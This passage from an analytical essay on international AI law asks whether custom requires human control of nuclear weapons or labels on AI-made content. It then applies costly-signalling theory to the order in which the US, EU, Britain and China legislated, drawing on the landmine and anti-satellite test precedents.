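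An advocate of compulsory labels could look for an older rule to support them, as with nuclear weapons. International law's ban on coercive interference in other states' internal affairs might well cover a government that used deepfakes to stop a foreign election, but it has little to do with labels on a private company's holiday pictures. Human rights law does not clearly help either. It protects the right to receive information, which might favour labels, but it also protects freedom of expression, so governments must justify compulsory labels as necessary restrictions on what a speaker may publish. At most, human rights law clearly supports allowing governments to require labels within limits.

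The national laws are most useful as evidence for the permissive rule that a state may require labels on AI-made content offered to people on its territory, even by foreign companies. Every law in the table supports this rule. Foreign companies have lobbied against particular requirements, as they did in India, but governments have generally not disputed a state's right to impose them. Their silence is some evidence that they accept the rule because, unlike Brazil in the earlier example of recruitment software, they have companies that must comply. The permission follows from a state's ordinary power over business on its territory, so there is little reason to call it a new custom on AI.

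### The two results side by side

| | A human must take any decision to use nuclear weapons | Every state must require labels on AI-made images, audio and text |
|---|---|---|
| States acting | Nine can act; five have endorsed human control in connection with AI | At least 32, of which 27 act through one EU law |
| Uniformity | No known breach, but outsiders cannot check; North Korea's law points the other way | Low: the laws differ on text, on visible labels and on who must act |
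| Specially affected states | All nine nuclear-armed states, with India, Russia, Israel and North Korea unclear or doubtful | The United States and China, as homes of the main AI companies; only China has a national duty |
| Evidence of opinio juris | Very little: governments refer to policy, need or responsible behaviour | None in the official reasons for the laws |
| Verdict | Not established, though IHL already requires a human judgement before an attack | Absent; a state's right to require labels is well supported |

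For nuclear weapons, a single joint declaration could supply the missing evidence. In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". If the same five declared that international law, not just their own policy, requires a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, the verdict would probably change to "established". Most non-nuclear states already want human control, so few would object. North Korea's law would remain an obstacle, and lawyers would still argue about orders given in advance.

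Fifty more labelling statutes passed for the same domestic reasons would not change the conclusion. It would change if several states with labelling laws, from different regions, formally protested to a government without one that it was breaking international law. Even then the rule would only be forming, because the laws would still differ and the United States would still be missing. A protest would at least force the accused government to say whether it thought the duty existed.

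## What the order of lawmaking reveals about a state's intentions

Some states legislate at home before they ask others to accept a rule, while others call for the rule first and promise a law later. Legislating first is sometimes a good reason to trust a state, but governments pass laws for many reasons and can undo some of them quickly. Political scientists have a theory of when an act reveals what a government intends to do.

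### Tying hands and sinking costs

A state that wants its rivals to limit military AI has a reason to promise the same limits, whether or not it means to keep them, so its rivals discount the promise. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on American security commitments, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea, from the 1950s, that a state can make a commitment more credible by making it hard to back out.

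The political scientist James Fearon built on this idea. A costly signal is an act that conveys intentions credibly because a state without those intentions would find it too expensive. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders tie their hands by creating costs they will bear only if they later fail to follow through, such as punishment by voters. They sink costs by spending money at the outset that they cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands makes war more likely.

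In his work on threats and military crises, Fearon distinguished signals that sink costs from signals that tie a government's hands. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same distinction to international institutions, which may matter because joining them is a costly signal or because they create commitments. An AI statute can do both. The regulator's budget is a sunk cost, and the courts, companies and voters that would resist repeal tie the government's hands.

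Scholars disagree about how much leaders suffer for breaking their word. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders are seldom punished for empty threats, because they keep their threats vague and the public cares more about the outcome. Many scholars expect democracies to send stronger signals because opposition parties can attack a broken promise. Jessica Weeks argued that the elites around some autocrats can punish them too. For laws, the practical question is who could punish the government for a repeal.

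### A numerical example

Suppose a government asks its rivals to give up a type of autonomous weapon. They will agree if they believe it will give up the weapon too, and their agreement is worth 10 points to the government. A committed government has little use for the weapon and loses 2 points by giving it up, while a bluffing government wants it badly and would lose 12. Either kind of government can pass a law against the weapon, wait for its rivals to join, and then keep the law or break it. Breaking it brings a penalty in lost votes, court cases and damaged alliances.

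| What the government does, if its rivals believe the law | Committed | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Passes no law, so its rivals don't join | 0 | 0 |
| Passes the law and keeps it | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Passes the law and breaks it, with a penalty of 15 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Passes the law and breaks it, with a penalty of 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

If the penalty is 15, the bluffing government loses by passing the law, whether it keeps or breaks it, so it does not pass one. Rivals who see a law can therefore conclude that the government is committed. If the penalty is only 3, the bluffing government gains 7 points by passing the law and breaking it later. Governments of both kinds would pass the law, so rivals learn nothing from it and have no reason to join.

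A law distinguishes the two governments only if breaking or repealing it would lose a government more than 10 points, the value of being believed. The committed government loses nothing from a heavy penalty, because it never expects to incur it.

Spending money in advance can fail as a signal even when the sum is large. Suppose there is no penalty for breaking the law, and being believed is worth 8 points to a committed government and 10 to a bluffing one. If the government must first spend 5 points on inspectors, both would pay. Any bill large enough to deter the bluffing government would also deter the committed one. Destroying the weapons and the factory works better because the committed government loses only 2 points and the bluffing one loses 12. In Fearon's crises, equal spending can work because the committed leader cares more about the dispute and has more to gain from being believed.

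When reading a law, it helps to ask how easily the government could repeal it and whether the government gave up anything it wanted by passing it. The law's date matters mainly as a clue to the answers.

### Who moved first

| State | National step | International step | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, 21 November 2012 | First CCW meeting on the subject, May 2014; GGE, 2017 | Home first |
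| EU | Commission proposes the AI Act, 21 April 2021; in force 1 August 2024 | Council of Europe treaty talks, from 2022; Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Home first, with some overlap |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms, March 2022; on generative AI, 15 August 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October 2023 | Home first |
| Britain | No AI bill by early December 2026 | Bletchley summit, November 2023; G20 agreement sought for November 2027 | International text first |
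| China | Promise of a faster AI law, 3 November 2026 | Call for global rules at the same press conference | Both together |

Some of these dates are less decisive than they look. The EU's entry depends on which date one uses. A Council of Europe committee had been doing preparatory work on a convention since 2019, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and the Act was still a proposal, not binding law, at the time of the Bletchley summit.

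### The American directive

The Pentagon's directive requiring human judgement over autonomous weapons came five years before the UN Group of Governmental Experts, which formally began in 2017, according to the Lieber Institute. This order can be read as a signal that the United States restrained its own forces before anyone asked. The campaign group Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban two days before the directive's date, but a Pentagon working group had been drafting the text long before that.

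The early date also weakens the signalling explanation, because a government cannot easily signal in talks that do not yet exist. The directive's more immediate purpose was to tell American officials and weapons developers what the Pentagon would approve. It gave up little, since it banned no class of weapon and the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. There was also little to copy in 2012. Military advantage is the more serious rival explanation, because a flexible standard suits the country with the most advanced forces.

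Evidence that the directive had stopped a weapon that commanders wanted would favour the signalling reading. The waiver notices that Congress now requires may supply some of this evidence, since a long record without waivers would suggest that the Pentagon takes the review seriously. President Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive is another test. If the Pentagon keeps the human judgement standard while the White House presses for speed, that will be better evidence of commitment than the directive's age.

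### The EU and the Brussels Effect

The EU used its unfinished law as a bargaining position. Fortune (2023) reported, citing documents that circulated before the Bletchley summit, that the bloc wanted any agreed approach to match its own AI legislation. The EU had spent more than two years on the Act and had a clear interest in international rules that resembled it.

Industrial advantage was probably not the main aim of the EU's AI Act, although the Act mostly burdens foreign companies because few of the largest AI developers are European. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models, partly to protect young European firms such as Mistral. The final Act contains such rules anyway, and legislators would probably have given way on this point if they had mainly wanted to help European industry.

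EU law can also spread because the EU's market is large, a process the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the Brussels Effect. Companies accept strict rules to sell to the EU's hundreds of millions of fairly wealthy consumers, and they follow the same rules elsewhere if it is cheaper to make one product for the whole world. Foreign legislatures may then copy the EU's law, sometimes because companies that already comply lobby for it.

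The Brussels effect needs a large market, a capable regulator and rules stricter than other countries'. It also works best where customers cannot easily move away and companies cannot cheaply make a separate version for Europe. Software may not meet the last condition, because a company can switch off a feature in one region or release a model there months later.

The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu think the AI Act may well spread to other countries, but they doubt this would serve the EU's purposes because they see the Act as a product safety law that protects fundamental rights poorly. Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity, and damage to rights often does not fit that formula. The Act also sets few duties for systems outside its high-risk categories, so it is less strict than its reputation suggests. Countries that copy it would copy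 these gaps, and the EU might then find it harder to close them by treaty. Almada and Radu also criticised the EU for using the Council of Europe talks to spread the Act's approach instead of strengthening the protection of rights.

If a company in Brazil follows European rules because of the Brussels Effect, we can infer nothing about the Brazilian government's intentions from the company's conduct. Even if Brazil's parliament copies the EU AI Act, it may do so for convenience or trade.

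The EU's recent delay helps distinguish governments that follow the EU from those with their own reasons for legislating. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. South Korea's AI law still took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's in March, so neither government was simply following the European calendar. But South Korea also gave companies a grace period of at least a year before any fines. A government that kept a rule after the EU had dropped it would be much clearer evidence of independent reasons.

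### Britain's choice to wait

Britain has twice put the international text first. When it hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023, it had no plans for an AI-specific law, as Newsday reported at the time. In July 2024 a new Labour government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill.

In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global AI agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he gave more detail to the Liaison Committee, a House of Commons committee that questions prime ministers. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact":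 human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. The British government aims for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and has set no timetable for a bill.

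Britain is asking other countries to accept limits on AI before imposing any on its own developers. A sincere government could make this choice, although it looks like weak evidence of sincerity under the signalling theory. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so a British law would have limited reach and might push some work abroad. A government that worries about this has good reason to want the large economies to move together. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) similarly argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) records Burnham telling MPs that some people in the AI laboratories thought intervention was needed.

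Domestic politics is an equally plausible explanation, because an international negotiation lets ministers postpone a choice that divides them. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the existing legal landscape "patchy and confused" and pressed the government to act immediately. That month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), assured another committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

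Britain has meanwhile spent money on AI security. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October (Narayan, 2026), announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and described the AI Security Institute, a government body where more than 100 technical specialists test advanced models. The latest budget added £500 million for such testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. These are sunk costs, but Britain would want better cyber defences even without any interest in a global agreement, so the spending resembles the inspectors in the numerical example.

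Parliament could send a stronger signal, without putting Britain far ahead of other countries, by passing an act now that would take effect when the G20 agreed on a compact, or on a fixed date if it did not. If ministers refused even that, or if the talks failed and no bill followed, domestic politics would be the better explanation for the delay.

### China's two sequences

China regulated AI at home before it published its international proposals, but that order is weak evidence of how it would behave under an international agreement. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI all took effect before President Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Those rules included controls on political content that the Chinese leadership wanted anyway, so a government that was bluffing about its international proposals could have passed them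 without giving up anything it wanted to keep.

In November 2026, China was pursuing a domestic AI law and international AI rules at the same time. Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, told a press conference that the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise and noted that China still had no single national AI statute. According to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang also said that several AI security incidents that year showed that no country could solve the problem alone, and called for global rules and joint safety standards. Qilu Evening News' *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026) reports that China is also working to make its new World AI Cooperation Organization operational.

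Announcing a law does not commit a government to passing it, and this announcement repeated earlier promises. The justice minister had promised faster work on AI legislation in March, and the planning agency itself made a similar promise on 31 July, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. The cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan dropped it, with little visible consequence for the government. Other states can reasonably wait for a published draft.

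Industrial advantage is the strongest rival explanation. People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that China's market regulator and its partners led work on 29 general standards and 49 for particular sectors. The regulator described this as turning China's industrial practices into "global public goods". If international standards follow what Chinese companies already do, their foreign competitors have to do most of the adjusting. This explanation would be weaker if China backed a standard that obliged its own leading developers to change their products.

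Copying is harder to rule out until a draft appears. A repeated mistake would be one clue. Sun and Yusufu, who work at Chinese universities, suggest compulsory liability insurance for high-risk AI and cite the AI Act as a model, although the Act does not require suppliers to have such insurance. If a Chinese bill included the same idea with the same attribution, it would probably have come from the scholarly literature.

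### Postponement and repeal

A repeal shows how hard it was for a government to abandon a law. President Trump ended President Biden's AI order with a signature on taking office, as he had promised in his campaign. The Republican platform had included that promise since July 2024, so other governments had about six months' warning that the order was a poor guide to future American conduct.

The EU could not change course so easily. Postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules took about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, because the European Parliament and the national governments both had to agree. They moved the deadlines but kept the rules. The episode shows that the Act does constrain the EU, though less than its original deadlines suggested.

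One explanation for the delay is that companies were still waiting for technical standards. The Commission's first proposal supports this, because it linked the new deadlines to the arrival of the standards. A second explanation is that European governments had become more worried about competing with American and Chinese companies. A further delay after the standards were ready, or a decision to weaken the duties themselves, would support the second explanation.

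Britain has also postponed AI legislation, but its intentions are harder to infer because ministers had only promised a bill and could let time pass without any formal decision. The EU had fixed dates in law and had to defend changing them.

### Landmines and anti-satellite missiles

In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to pass a law banning anti-personnel mines. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were then revising its rules on mines, and in May 1996 they adopted tighter restrictions but no ban, partly because they needed consensus. That October Canada invited states that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the CCW. Belgium hosted one of the conferences that followed, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997.

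The treaty entered into force in March 1999 and binds only its parties, now about 160 states. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. A 2005 study of customary humanitarian law by the International Committee of the Red Cross found that custom did not yet forbid all use of anti-personnel mines, although states were moving towards an obligation to eliminate them. Belgium's law therefore helped produce a treaty but not a general customary ban. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, a step that is not possible with a customary rule.

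Belgium's 1995 ban on anti-personnel mines was a credible signal because it was a statute and Belgium went on to destroy its stocks. But the order of events alone would not have identified the committed states. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, but it kept them for its own forces and never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Belgium's law also did not cause the treaty by itself, since campaigners, the Red Cross and the Canadian government did much to bring it about.

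The second precedent began in April 2022, when Vice President Kamala Harris pledged that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Five months earlier, a Russian test had produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against and India abstained.

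No treaty followed, and no customary ban has formed. The result is soft law, consisting of a non-binding resolution and matching pledges by more than 30 other governments, most of which had no anti-satellite missiles to test. The United States, Russia, China and India have the most relevant practice, since only they have destroyed a satellite with such a missile, and of the four only the United States has accepted the limit.

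The United States gave up little by pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, because it had last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008 and depends heavily on satellites that debris could damage. The pledge was also only a statement of policy, which a later president could withdraw. Congress could have bound presidents by passing a statute against such tests, but even a statute would not have shown that the United States thought international law forbade them.

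### When a costly act also shows legal belief

According to the United Nations International Law Commission's commentary on custom, practice that burdens a state or harms its interests is stronger evidence of opinio juris. This resembles Fearon's theory, but the reasoning is different. Fearon treats the burden as evidence that a government means what it says. The Commission reasons that the burden makes convenience a less likely explanation of the conduct, which leaves more room for a sense of legal duty.

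A government may also accept a cost because its voters demand it, because it thinks the practice is right, or because it hopes that other states will follow. Belgium's ban fits all three explanations, and none of them requires a belief that custom already outlawed mines. If a state bears a cost to persuade its rivals to accept a treaty, the expected treaty is its reward, so the conduct is not clearly against its interests and carries less weight under the commentary's remark. Evidence that a law was a deliberate signal therefore weakens the inference from its cost to a legal belief.

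Tied hands also fit the remark less well than sunk costs. In the numerical example, the committed government loses only 2 points under the law, however large the penalty for breaking it. Its signal may be perfectly credible even though it gives up very little. A lawyer who relies on the commentary needs evidence of what the state actually gave up.

A state can bind itself under international law by making a public and specific declaration that it intends to be binding. In 1974, for example, the ICJ held that France had bound itself by publicly declaring that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But such an obligation falls on that state alone, whereas opinio juris concerns a rule that applies to other states as well. Calling the American pledge on missile tests a policy, or a norm of responsible behaviour, also makes it harder to argue that the United States intended a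 legal commitment.

One act can be both a costly signal and evidence of legal belief if the state gives up something it wanted and explains the decision by citing existing law. Suppose a defence ministry cancels an autonomous drone because its lawyers conclude that commanders could not predict which people it would attack. The cancelled programme is a sunk cost. If the minister then tells parliament that IHL forbids any state to use such a drone, that is evidence of opinio juris. Lawyers following the commentary also look at how states in a position to react respond, so a protest to another government that used a similar drone would strengthen the case. If the minister had cited only the budget, the cancellation would still be state practice, but it would not be evidence of opinio juris.
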